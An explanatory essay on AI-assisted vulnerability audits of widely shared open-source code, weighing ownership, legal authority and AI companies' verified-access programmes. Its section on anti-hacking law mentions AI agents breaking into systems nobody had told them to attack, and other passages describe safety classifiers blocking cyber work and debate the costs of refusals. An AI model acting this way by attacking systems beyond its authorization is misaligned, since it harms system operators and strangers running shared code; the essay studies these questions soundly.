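# How an AI should handle requests to audit code that is widely deployed elsewhere

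## The request and why shared code changes it

Programmers now ask AI assistants to check source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to make software do things its operator does not allow, such as running a stranger's commands or revealing private files. When only one organisation runs the code, this is routine maintenance. But much code runs in thousands of places at once, because programmers build products from parts that other people wrote and published. If an assistant finds a flaw in such a part for one user, it has also found a flaw in every other product that uses the part, even if the user owns the copy being checked.

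Suppose a developer gives an AI assistant the source of an image-reading library, which other programs use to turn image files into pictures on a screen. The developer writes "we own this" and asks the assistant to find the security holes and show that they are real. The developer doesn't say where the code runs, but it matches a public library used in phones, web browsers and the servers where websites process their visitors' photographs.

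That public library is open source, which means anyone may read, copy, change and ship the code under the terms of a licence. Its maintainers decide what goes into the official version, which is called upstream. Everyone who copies, modifies or ships that version is downstream, and an upstream flaw normally reaches all of them. Some downstream groups develop a separate copy in their own direction. This copy, called a fork, usually still shares most of its code with the original.

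Software normally depends on other people's code. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) reports "many billion installations" of curl, the data-transfer tool that Stenberg leads, and depicts modern software as a layer of custom code on top of thirteen components. A developer who asks for a check of "our product" may therefore be submitting mostly other people's work without thinking about it.

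### Who might be asking

At least six different people could have typed the developer's message.

- The maintainer of the public library, who can put a fix into the official version. Maintainers do use AI this way. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), AI tools prompted two to three hundred bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities.
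- The owner of a fork, who controls that copy and nothing else. A flaw in the lines this person added concerns only the fork's users. A flaw in the inherited lines concerns everyone.
- A company that ships an unmodified copy inside its product. Its staff may say "we own this" quite sincerely, meaning the product. They can update what they ship, though they wrote none of the library.
- A hired auditor, working for any of the people above or for a sponsor. In 2026 the security firm Calif audited PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, with money from OpenAI, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports.
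- A bug hunter, who looks for flaws in other people's code in order to report them. This no longer takes much training. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. It was in a plugin for the website system WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use, and the reporter then disclosed it.
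- Someone with no connection to the code at all, who may be curious or may want to break into a phone.

The words and the files could be the same in all six cases. So could the assistant's answer, if it went by nothing else.

### One flaw, many copies

Unlike a vulnerability in the library, one in the code of a payroll program that a company wrote for itself and runs on a single server affects only that installation. The company that asked about the vulnerability can fix it, and the finding is then of little use to anyone. The people at risk are mostly the company's employees, who know whom to complain to.

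The image library differs on every one of those points, and a case from 2023 shows how widely a flaw in such a library can spread. Researchers had found a vulnerability in libwebp, the library that reads and writes images in the WebP format. An attacker could run code on a victim's device if the victim only opened a malicious image. Paganini (2023), in *Watch out! CVE-2023-5129 in libwebp library affects millions applications*, recounts that researchers first thought the problem was in Google's Chrome browser alone, but it turned out to affect every application that used the library to process WebP images. NCSC's *WebP Vulnerability CVE-2023-4863* (2023), an alert from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, lists Firefox, Edge and several versions of Linux among the affected products and warns that custom applications might also be at risk. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4863* adds servers that process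 images. Attackers were already using the flaw, and the Irish centre had to advise organisations to find out which of their own applications contained libwebp.

Specialists examining the flaw at first misjudged who was exposed to it. The developer in the invented example is unlikely to do better, and an assistant that sees only the source files has no list of the products that contain them.

Suppose the assistant finds a flaw of this kind in code that the developer's fork inherited, and the developer repairs the fork the same day. Every other copy is still vulnerable. To protect those copies, the upstream maintainers have to learn of the flaw and write a patch that removes it. Each downstream product then has to add the patch and ship a new version, which the owners of the phones and servers have to install. The process can stall at any of these steps. In *Finding missing security backports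 with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses fixes that a project has added to its main branch, the line of code its developers currently work on, but not to a version it has released. Nisimi calls these "backport gaps". Even a released fix may reach few machines. Anthropic (2026) cautions, on its public dashboard of flaws reported to open-source projects, that an upstream patch does not guarantee wide installation.

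Volunteers do much of this work, which slows it further. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's business customers patched vulnerabilities quickly with its tools, while open-source projects made slower progress. It attributes much of the difference to the fact that the businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteer maintainers and private reporting.

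Repairing one copy in public can reveal the flaw in the others, because anyone can compare a public fork's code before and after the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, which is code or input that an attacker can use to take advantage of it. If he is right, projects can count on less time than they used to between the first hint of a flaw and the first attack. A developer who fixes a public fork could therefore leave the other copies in more danger than before.

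The people who run those other copies have not agreed to the audit, do not know it is happening, and cannot ask the assistant to hold something back or to warn them. They may still have to deal with the result. PHP, for example, runs on nearly 70% of websites. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that when two critical flaws in PHP became public in October 2026, some site owners took services offline until they could patch, including certain services at Wikipedia.

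Security people call this kind of help dual use because it serves both defenders and attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of identifying a vulnerability in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). An attacker can exploit the vulnerability and a defender can patch it. That is true of private code as well, but sharing changes the balance between the two uses. A fork owner who uses the finding defensively protects one copy, while an attacker can use it against every unpatched copy. The maintainer is the exception, because a maintainer's fix can eventually reach everyone.

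### What a refusal costs

An assistant could avoid all this by declining, and little would be lost if assistants were as poor at the task as they were a few years ago. In 2026 they find serious flaws in some of the most heavily used software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Anthropic reports that the maintainers have since patched it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that validated, and generated patches for, 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The two PHP flaws had been there for decades. Calif used only generally available models in its PHP work, though Constantin reports the firm's view that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model did.

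The models also raise many false alarms. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a study in which Echo, a security vendor, ran three models on three widely used open-source projects and got 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and code that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained, and the models had rated many of these too severely. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, says that a model with many false alarms still needs skilled people to sort its output. It adds that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source projects, major browsers and the Linux kernel. If that is right, assistants are best at auditing the code in which a single flaw exposes the most people.

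So a refusal has drawbacks, the most obvious being that the flaw stays in place. If the developer in the example was the maintainer, it stays in every phone, browser and server that carries the library. It is harder to say whether somebody else will then find it, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, complained in May of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's private security list, because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes the kernel's new documentation, in which the security team says several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Torvalds concluded that bugs AI detects are "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. PHP fits this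 pattern, since Calif found the first flaw in August and the security company Wiz independently found both flaws weeks later, as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges.

Of Echo's 121 potential issues, all three models found only one, and 100 were each found by a single model. This low overlap is compatible with Torvalds's observation, because he was describing many people with the same tools, while Echo compared different models. The PHP case resembles the one Torvalds described, since Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A flaw that one popular model can find is therefore probably within reach of that model's other users, but somebody who relies on a different model may well miss it. Three projects are too few to support a firmer conclusion. For a library inside phones and browsers, it seems safer to assume that other people are looking.

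Some of them are attackers. Google has reported the first known case in which attackers used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that was not yet publicly known (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*).

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) takes this argument furthest. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, argues that maintainers and attackers can now run the same models and find more or less the same bugs. On this view, the scarce thing is the work of telling real flaws from false ones. That weakens both the case for refusing an audit and the complaint against refusing, because an attacker or maintainer who is turned away can ask another model. But Valsorda gives no counts, and Echo's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone gets the same bugs. If models find different bugs, a maintainer turned away by one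 assistant may never learn of a flaw it would have found.

The alternatives are cheap. One of Echo's three models, GLM-5.3 from the company Z.ai, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Its share of the hunt cost about $22, against $303 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and it found valid issues that Mythos missed. But Mitchell notes that it was the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. So when a better model refuses, people who lack the skill or time to sort through GLM-5.3's output still lose useful help, and that description fits amateur attackers and overworked volunteer maintainers about equally well.

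## What owning code does and does not permit

The developer in the example gives "we own this" as the one reason the assistant should help. AI companies give that claim a good deal of weight in their terms of use, and it seems natural that people may inspect what is theirs. But with shared code, the claim can be true in one sense and false in three others, and which sense matters depends on what the developer wants to do next.

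### Four things "my code" can mean

In the strict legal sense, owning code means holding the copyright in it. The copyright normally belongs to whoever wrote the code, or to their employer, and the holder can decide who may copy, change and distribute it. In an open-source project with many contributors, each may hold the copyright in their own lines, including someone who sent in one fix ten years ago.

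A licence is permission from the copyright holders. Since the image library is open source, everyone who has a copy has that permission, including the developer's company.

The maintainers have authority over the official version, though this authority is more practical than legal. They control the place where the project publishes its code, and other programmers treat what appears there as the real library. A maintainer who took over from the original authors may have written very little of the code.

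Some people say "our code" when they mean a running system. A company that runs a photo website, for example, controls its servers and decides who may test them, but its staff may never have looked at the source code of a library those servers use.

Suppose the developer's company forked the library five years ago, added support for one camera maker's files, and now uses the fork on its own photo-printing website. The company holds the copyright in the camera code and a licence to the rest, and it has full authority over the fork but none over the upstream library. It operates its own web servers, but not the phones, browsers and other companies' servers that contain the same code inherited from the library. An honest developer could still say "we own this" about the whole folder.

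A developer needs only the licence, which anyone can have, to look for flaws in their copy of an open-source library. Fixing the library for everyone requires authority over the upstream project, and testing a flaw on a running server requires the operator's permission. None of these requires holding the copyright, which is what a lawyer would call ownership. Copyright matters more for closed-source code, where the holder can withhold the source from everyone else.

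### A copy on a laptop and somebody else's server

If the developer tests the library on their own laptop and finds an image that crashes it, the test has affected no one else's computer. But if they then upload that image to a competitor's website to see whether the same flaw crashes the site, they are interfering with a machine that someone else runs.

When the US Congress added rules on security testing to copyright law in 1998, it explained them using the example of a door lock. *Security Testing*, a chapter of Digital Law Online's treatise on software law, reprints the passage. A buyer may take a lock home and try to pick it in any way they like, but needs another person's consent to try to pick a lock already installed on that person's door. By the same logic, the lock's manufacturer needs that consent too, so having written the image library does not give its maintainers the right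 to attack the phones it runs on.

The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also concerns access to computers, and several of its offences consist of accessing one "without authorization". The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of the manual for federal prosecutors, allows such a charge only if nobody with the power to permit the access did so and the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized. These conditions are the same regardless of who wrote the software on the machine.

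Under a policy in the same section since May 2022, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owners does not qualify. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it added that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith.

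The condition about a class of devices is relevant to shared code because it concerns more than the single machine. A developer who finds an inherited flaw, repairs the company's fork and tells nobody has broken no anti-hacking law by working on the company's own computers, but has done nothing for the class of products that carry the library. Owning a copy would not be enough to meet the department's own idea of good faith.

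The policy offers researchers limited protection. It guides prosecutors but gives defendants no right they could enforce in court. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a law firm's note to clients, notes that the policy does not affect civil suits under the Act or state computer-crime laws. Someone who tests a live server in good faith but without permission may avoid federal charges, but the server's operator can still sue.

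Section 1201 of the copyright statute also forbids people to break technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a device's built-in software. A permanent exception allows security testing, but only if the computer's owner or operator authorizes it. One factor in deciding who qualifies is whether the tester used the results solely for the security of that owner or operator, or shared them directly with the system's developer.

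Good-faith security research also has a temporary exemption, which the Librarian of Congress reconsiders every three years. The current version covers devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, and other people's computers if the owner or operator agrees. The researcher does not need the copyright holder's agreement. The conditions on avoiding harm and on using the results closely match the Justice Department's because the department took its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the head of the Copyright Office. The exemption does not protect researchers from the anti-hacking law.

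Section 1201 hardly matters for the image library, because open-source code has no lock on it. It matters when a user brings an assistant the software from a router or camera they bought. According to *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide from the advocacy project Disclose.io, the exemption is fairly clear-cut to apply, because the researcher owns the device and has it in their possession. The anti-hacking law is harder to apply, because it depends on what somebody else has authorized.

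The research exemption will probably continue. The Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) records that on October 28, 2026 the office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for the repair of medical devices. Renewal would keep the research exemption in force until October 2030, but the Librarian of Congress makes the final decision.

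It is less settled whether the anti-hacking law fits AI agents. For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked lawyers and officials about incidents in which agents broke into systems nobody had told them to attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the Act as it stands. The attorney Elimu Kajunju argues that after several such incidents, an AI company can no longer claim it doesn't know what its agents might do. Neither view would help a user who deliberately uses an agent to attack a stranger's server. Johnson explains that people who use software to attack a victim for their own profit can face charges themselves.

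These rules depend on who controls the computer, what the tester intends and what the tester does with the results, not on who owns the code. They are US law, and other countries set different limits.

### What the companies' terms cover

OpenAI uses wording close to the law's for its Daybreak programme, which loosens the cybersecurity restrictions on its models for approved customers. The programme covers only systems, applications, accounts, networks or data that users "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". Users who don't own a system can still qualify by operating it or having explicit permission to test or analyze it.

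The wording fits an open-source library less well. Nobody needs explicit authorization to analyse the image library, since the licence already lets everyone read the code, and it is not obvious who would grant that authorization. A user could reasonably treat the licence as the authorization, or argue that a copy on their own laptop is a system they operate. A cautious company lawyer might accept neither argument and tell staff not to audit other people's open-source code.

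Daybreak customers must also accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which does not use ownership as a criterion. The policy defines abuse as compromising an information system, and includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or beyond the authorization given. Customers outside Daybreak can still use the ordinary models, with standard safeguards, for secure code review and patching.

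Anthropic's page for its *Cyber Verification Program*, its counterpart to Daybreak, says that all users of its generally available models may use them for "finding vulnerabilities in your own source code". If users try to validate an exploit, the company's safety classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests they judge dangerous, may interrupt the work. The page does not define "your own". Most people would call a fork their own, but far fewer would say so of a library they had copied unchanged, although the licence gives them the same right to read both.

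Claude Security, a scanning product for enterprise customers, has a stricter rule. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* allows customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have all the necessary rights to scan. They may not scan code that third parties own or have licensed to them, including open-source projects "other than those included in your company's codebase(s)". A company may therefore scan the image library only if the library is part of its codebase.

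In early 2026, the waitlist terms for Anthropic's Claude Code Security allowed a customer to scan an open-source project only if the customer maintained it or actively contributed to it. A company that ships the image library but has never sent its maintainers a fix could not have scanned it under those terms, but it can under the current rule. A contributor whose employer doesn't use the library qualified before and no longer does. The current rule suits ordinary businesses better, because most of them use far more open source than they contribute to. But the old terms favored active contributors, who are more likely to get a fix into the official version.

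Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws its own researchers find in open-source software, and in closed-source software where the company has obtained authorization. Anthropic can therefore audit a public library without asking permission, while a Claude Security customer may scan it only if it is part of the customer's codebase.

That looks like a double standard, but Anthropic's commitments in the same document are a fair defense of it. Anthropic promises to have a human researcher confirm its findings before reporting them, to notify the maintainers, and to agree on a pace before sending one project a large batch. The scope clause for Claude Security doesn't require customers to do any of this. If this is the reason for the difference, then Anthropic's real concern is what happens to the findings, and it uses ownership as a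 proxy because ownership is easier to write into a contract.

### Should ownership decide the matter?

The companies' terms come without an argument. One that would justify an ownership rule could run like this:

1. People are entitled to know about the flaws in what they own.
2. When the owner asks for an audit, nobody but the owner is at risk from it.
3. People who do not own the code have no good reason to look for its flaws.
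4. The assistant can tell owners from everybody else.

It would follow that the assistant should audit code for its owners and decline for others.

Owners are entitled to know about flaws in their code, but if the code is open source, everyone else is too, so owners have no special claim. A flaw in a payroll program that runs on one server mainly puts its owner at risk, but one in a widely used image library could also harm everyone else who uses it.

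The statement about non-owners is wrong too, since any company that depends on a library has good reason to worry about its flaws. Anthropic accepts this by letting Claude Security customers scan the open-source code in their codebases. Whether an assistant can tell owners from others depends on the evidence. Even if it always could, an ownership rule would give the wrong answer in some common situations.

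The company owns the camera code in its fork and has a licence to the rest, so a strict rule would confine the assistant to the camera code. The audit would then be poor, because flaws often arise where new code meets old, and the assistant has to read both. A looser rule that treated the whole fork as the company's own would let an attacker who wants to break into phones become an owner by copying the library. Anyone can fork a public project for free in a few seconds, and then has complete authority over the fork. The current Claude Security clause has a similar weakness, since a company can bring an open-source project within the clause's terms by adding the files to its codebase.

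A bundled dependency is somebody else's library inside a company's product. Stenberg described modern software as a layer of custom code on thirteen components. If an assistant audited only the custom layer, it would skip most of what an attacker could reach. The company has a strong claim to an audit of the whole product because it operates the product and its customers depend on it. This claim comes from using the library, so the company can have it even if it can't repair the library for anyone else.

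A contractor may have the right to audit code it does not own. Both AI companies allow for this, though neither does so neatly. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization. But on the same page, OpenAI answers "No" when asked whether people can use Daybreak for their customers, and refers those with outward-facing work to a partner programme. An auditor with a signed contract could read one answer as permission and the other as a prohibition. Anthropic's process is clearer but slower. A security firm that wants to run the models on clients' code must get separate approval for each service it offers, its own staff must operate the model, and the client may receive only finished work such as a report or patched code.

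For open source code, it may be hard to say whose permission a contractor would need. OpenAI paid for Calif's audit of PHP but doesn't own PHP. A client's permission matters a great deal when the code is private or the target is the client's server, but it adds little when the code is public and the work stays on the auditor's own machine.

An ownership rule would hurt independent bug hunters most. The reporter who found the WordPress flaw did not own the plugin and had no contract with anyone who did. An assistant that followed the rule would have refused to help, and the flaw would have stayed in place until someone else found it. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' products in return for rewards, to apply to its verification programme as individuals. But the page also describes approved access as covering "your organization's own code, products, and infrastructure",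 which hardly fits individuals who examine other people's software.

An assistant that considered only ownership would also help some people it should refuse. The owner of a fork could find a flaw in the inherited code and use it to extort other companies that ship the library. The Justice Department's definition of good faith excludes that person because it depends on purpose.

### The case for keeping the rule

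An ownership rule has the large advantage that people can understand and apply it. A customer can read "scan only your own code" and in most cases know what to do. A company can write it into a contract and close the account of anyone who breaks it. The Justice Department's standard is fairer, but prosecutors apply it after the fact, with evidence of what the person intended and did with the results. An assistant has to respond before the person has any results to use, often with only a message and some files as evidence.

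The rule also works much better for closed-source code, because few people have the source and most of them work for the owner or have the owner's permission. A stranger with another company's private source may have stolen it. Since nobody else can read the code, an assistant that refuses the stranger turns away few well-meaning auditors. Anthropic distinguishes between closed and open source in its own research, which makes more sense than applying a single rule to both.

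Companies also have legal reasons to want a simple rule. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten state bills on advanced AI, four of them now law. The bills require developers of large models to plan for catastrophic risks. None makes it an offence to do security research with AI, and none protects people who do it with permission. Ordinary audits fall far below the bills' thresholds. Michigan's bill, for instance, concerns incidents with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Disclose.io nevertheless suggests, as an inference, that the bills give developers one more reason to refuse doubtful requests. It acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

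Connecticut's law offers another simple rule. It defines a cyberattack as access that is "without authorization" or goes beyond what someone has granted, and that damages data or a system or makes them unavailable. An authorized test is therefore not an attack, whoever owns the software. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends the wording to other states but notes that it does not require AI companies to permit such tests. A rule based on authorization is nearly as easy to put in a contract as one based on ownership, and it covers the contractor. It still leaves out the bug hunter reading public code, unless the drafters add that an open-source licence gives enough permission to study a copy.

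Simplicity is a good reason for a company to put an ownership rule in its terms of use, but a weaker reason for an assistant to decide by ownership alone whether to answer. The people most likely to obey the rule are those who read the terms and mean to keep them, such as a careful bug hunter who sees the clause and gives up. Someone who plans to attack other people's phones will claim to own the code.

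## How a claim to own code can be checked

When the developer says "we own this", an AI company can ask which real person or organisation is behind the account, what work they do, such as maintaining software or testing it for clients, and whether they have authority over this particular code. Authority here means the right to change the code or to decide who may test the systems that run it. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others. A passport would establish the developer's identity and a letter from an employer would describe the job, but neither would show that the developer has authority over the image library.

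### What the conversation shows

The user's word is the easiest evidence to give and the weakest. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama respond when a user claims, without evidence, to have helped develop the model. None of the five accepted the claim. The four tested through ordinary chat interfaces replied that they could not confirm it from a conversation because they had no staff records, credentials or identity service to consult.

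A claim to own code deserves less suspicion than a claim to have developed a large language model, because most programmers have code of their own and very few people have developed such a model. But the assistant can't verify either claim. It may know the names of the image library's maintainers, but it can't tell whether the user is one of them. It can reasonably assume that the developer is honest, as long as it doesn't treat that assumption as verification. Adding "I am authorized" supplies no new evidence, and in some tests it made refusals more likely.

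The files themselves contain a little more evidence. Source files often open with a licence header, a comment that names the copyright holder and the licence. In the image library, the header would name the original authors. That contradicts "we own this" if the user means the copyright, but the owner of a fork, a company that ships the library and a hired auditor would all submit files with somebody else's name in the header. Anyone can also replace the name in seconds. A header is most informative when it marks the code as another company's confidential property, because the assistant then has a good reason to ask how the user got it.

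An assistant may also recognise the code from its training data, or find the public version if it can search the web. A close match shows that the code is public and probably runs in other people's products, though it doesn't identify the user. For an open-source library, I would still rank a match above the header, because it shows that a finding could affect strangers, whoever is asking. The absence of a match shows less, because the code might be private, a heavily rewritten fork, or a project newer than the model.

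### Daybreak, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the pilot scheme that became Daybreak, acknowledges the limits of relying on the conversation alone. It notes that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be a step towards a patch or an attack. OpenAI continued to screen requests but also began to check users. Such schemes are called verified access programmes.

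Daybreak has had two tiers since August 2026. Blue covers defensive work, and Red covers authorized attacks on systems and the development of exploits. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI asks them to go through these steps:

1. The applicant, who must be at least 18, signs in to an account on an eligible paid plan.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. They register at least two other ways to sign in, one of which must be a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard.
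3. They save recovery keys and sign in again.
4. They verify their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the verification company Persona handles this step, which includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the device.
5. They choose which hardware key to use for Daybreak and wait for a decision. Finishing the steps does not guarantee approval.

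OpenAI first planned to require the keys from September 1, 2026, and later gave existing users until October 1.

A company applies through an owner of its account, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Persona may run a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. Red needs a separate approval, and the company must enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through its central system. After approval, the normal restrictions stay until an owner lifts them for particular users or projects.

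The Blue tier removes the outer filters that block requests before the model can finish an answer, but it doesn't remove the model's own training to refuse. The Red tier gives customers a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test made up of advanced requests, many of them useful for attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Passing an identity check therefore gave an individual almost no additional help with these requests. The test included no routine defensive work, so it can't show how much Blue helps with that.

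Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on some of OpenAI's newer models. It does so on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard restrictions unless the customer has Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, though some have it as an exception. Blue may be enough if the developer in the example wants help judging how serious a flaw is or testing a patch, but the employer has to apply for Red if the developer wants a working exploit.

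### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme exists for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" because such work is dual use. Some people learn of the programme only when a block interrupts them. In September 2026, van de Meer described in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* how Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in the middle of a coding session and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer went through the application the same day. The safety classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

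In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its operator's permission. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks.

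All applicants use Anthropic's online portal and apply as an individual or an organisation. Individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug hunters, can apply only for Defense Access. They show a government photo ID, describe their security work and accept the terms, and may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to security measures such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team applications currently take longer. It reviews each Specialized application with the US government.

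Red Team applicants must also prove what they do. A testing firm can point to an accreditation or to a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for reporting a flaw. A company's in-house team has to document the company's security programme, name its lead, and provide either professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is one of the few questions about authority in either programme, and the applicant's answer covers tests that haven't happened yet.

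| Tier | Who can apply | What the applicant provides about authority |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | A promise to work only on systems they own, operate or have permission to test |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same promise |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Acceptance of the programme's terms |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | For in-house and government teams, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test |
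| Specialized Access | Organisations | Evidence that they may test this type of system |

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can avoid retention for internal work. Daybreak users aren't exempt from data retention by default either.

Approval covers only internal use, so a security firm needs separate approval to work on customers' code. The October version of the page left unclear whether internal use includes bug bounty research and private reporting of flaws. The current version includes both, provided the person works independently and not for a client, so an approved individual may examine software that belongs to someone else. But the page no longer lists searching one's own source code for vulnerabilities among the tasks open to everyone. It still lists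 code review, so a developer without approval must guess where code review ends and searching for vulnerabilities begins.

### What a connected repository proves

Both companies also sell tools that scan a whole repository, which holds a project's code and change history. The user must connect the repository to the tool, and this provides some evidence about the code that an ID check cannot.

Claude Security can connect to a customer's code in two ways. For code on GitHub, an owner of the customer's Claude account installs the Claude GitHub App and chooses which repositories it may read. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, which covers another feature that uses the app, says the installer also needs permission to install apps in the GitHub organisation. If a company runs GitHub on its own servers, Anthropic's *GitHub Enterprise Server* guide says that setup requires permission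 to create apps there. For other hosts, such as GitLab, Anthropic needs only the repository's address and a token (a kind of password for programs) that can read the code.

The token proves only that its holder has access to the code. A junior employee or a contractor whose project ended last month may still have one. Installing the app is better evidence because an administrator of the GitHub account has agreed to the connection.

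OpenAI's *Codex Security* tells users to connect and enable the GitHub repositories they want to scan, and it doesn't mention proof of ownership. Administrators can limit which of their colleagues use the tool, but those roles apply to the customer's staff, not the code. GitHub also requires an administrator of the account or organisation that owns the repository to approve the Codex connector, according to *Connecting GitHub to OpenAI Codex*, a help page from the software company Noibu. Amazon Web Services' *Connect GitHub* explicitly requires administrator access to the GitHub organisation, or owner access to the user account, to connect a similar tool, AWS Security Agent.

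Administrator approval comes close to proving authority over a private payroll program, but for the image library it proves authority over only one copy. An attacker who forks the library is the administrator of that fork, so the attacker could meet even the AWS requirement.

OpenAI has published one check that could distinguish a fork's owner from the project's maintainer. Its programme for open-source maintainers offers some of them access to Codex Security. *Codex for Open Source* restricts this benefit to core maintainers with write access, who can change the project's code directly, and OpenAI reviews each case. The *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* let OpenAI ask for information to verify an applicant's identity, connection to the repository, status as a maintainer and control of the repository, and rightly treat these as separate facts. OpenAI may also demand proof of control or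 authorization before granting access or while access continues, and may withdraw access if the authorization becomes unclear.

Having write access to the official image library would show that the developer can fix it upstream. The terms permit but don't require OpenAI to make these checks, and they don't specify what proof would be enough. A hosting site can confirm who controls a repository, but someone still has to establish that the repository is the official one.

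### Identity is not authority

If the developer passes the checks for Daybreak Blue and then submits the image library, OpenAI knows the developer's name but has learned nothing about the developer's rights over the library. A bank's security engineer could pass the same checks and submit source code stolen from a competitor. Neither company asks applicants to link a repository in its published application for verified access, so the application doesn't connect the applicant to the code.

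One reply is that identification makes people accountable. A user who has shown a passport and promised to test only authorized systems can lose access for breaking that promise, and the company knows who the user is. This should restrain an employee of an established firm, but it will do less to restrain a criminal who uses another person's documents.

A better reply for open-source code is that nobody needs authority to study it, so how the developer will use the findings matters more. A record of reporting flaws responsibly is better evidence of that than an administrator's role on GitHub. I find this convincing for a public library, but it doesn't help with private code, where authority to examine the source is the main issue. A repository check would provide evidence of this authority, which a passport cannot.

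A company can also limit what the user gets, which reduces the harm if it is mistaken about the user's authority. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest uses arise when people can direct the model themselves. Claude Security therefore runs Mythos in the background and returns findings and suggested fixes, and the user cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This protects private code and the payroll program's owner reasonably well. But with the image library, an accurate description of an unpatched flaw would itself save an attacker a lot of work.

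### Who has trouble qualifying

People who already have a career in security can most easily produce the evidence that the higher tiers require. A small testing firm without an accreditation, CVE credit or similar proof can still get Red Team Access, but only if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Someone a few months into a security career is unlikely to have these, and an individual can't apply at all.

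Defense Access is much more open, since individuals don't need certificates or a record of past findings. They still need a paid plan and a government ID, and Daybreak Blue also requires a hardware key. The reporter who found the WordPress flaw used free models, so both programmes would have excluded that person until they paid, although the ordinary models would have remained available.

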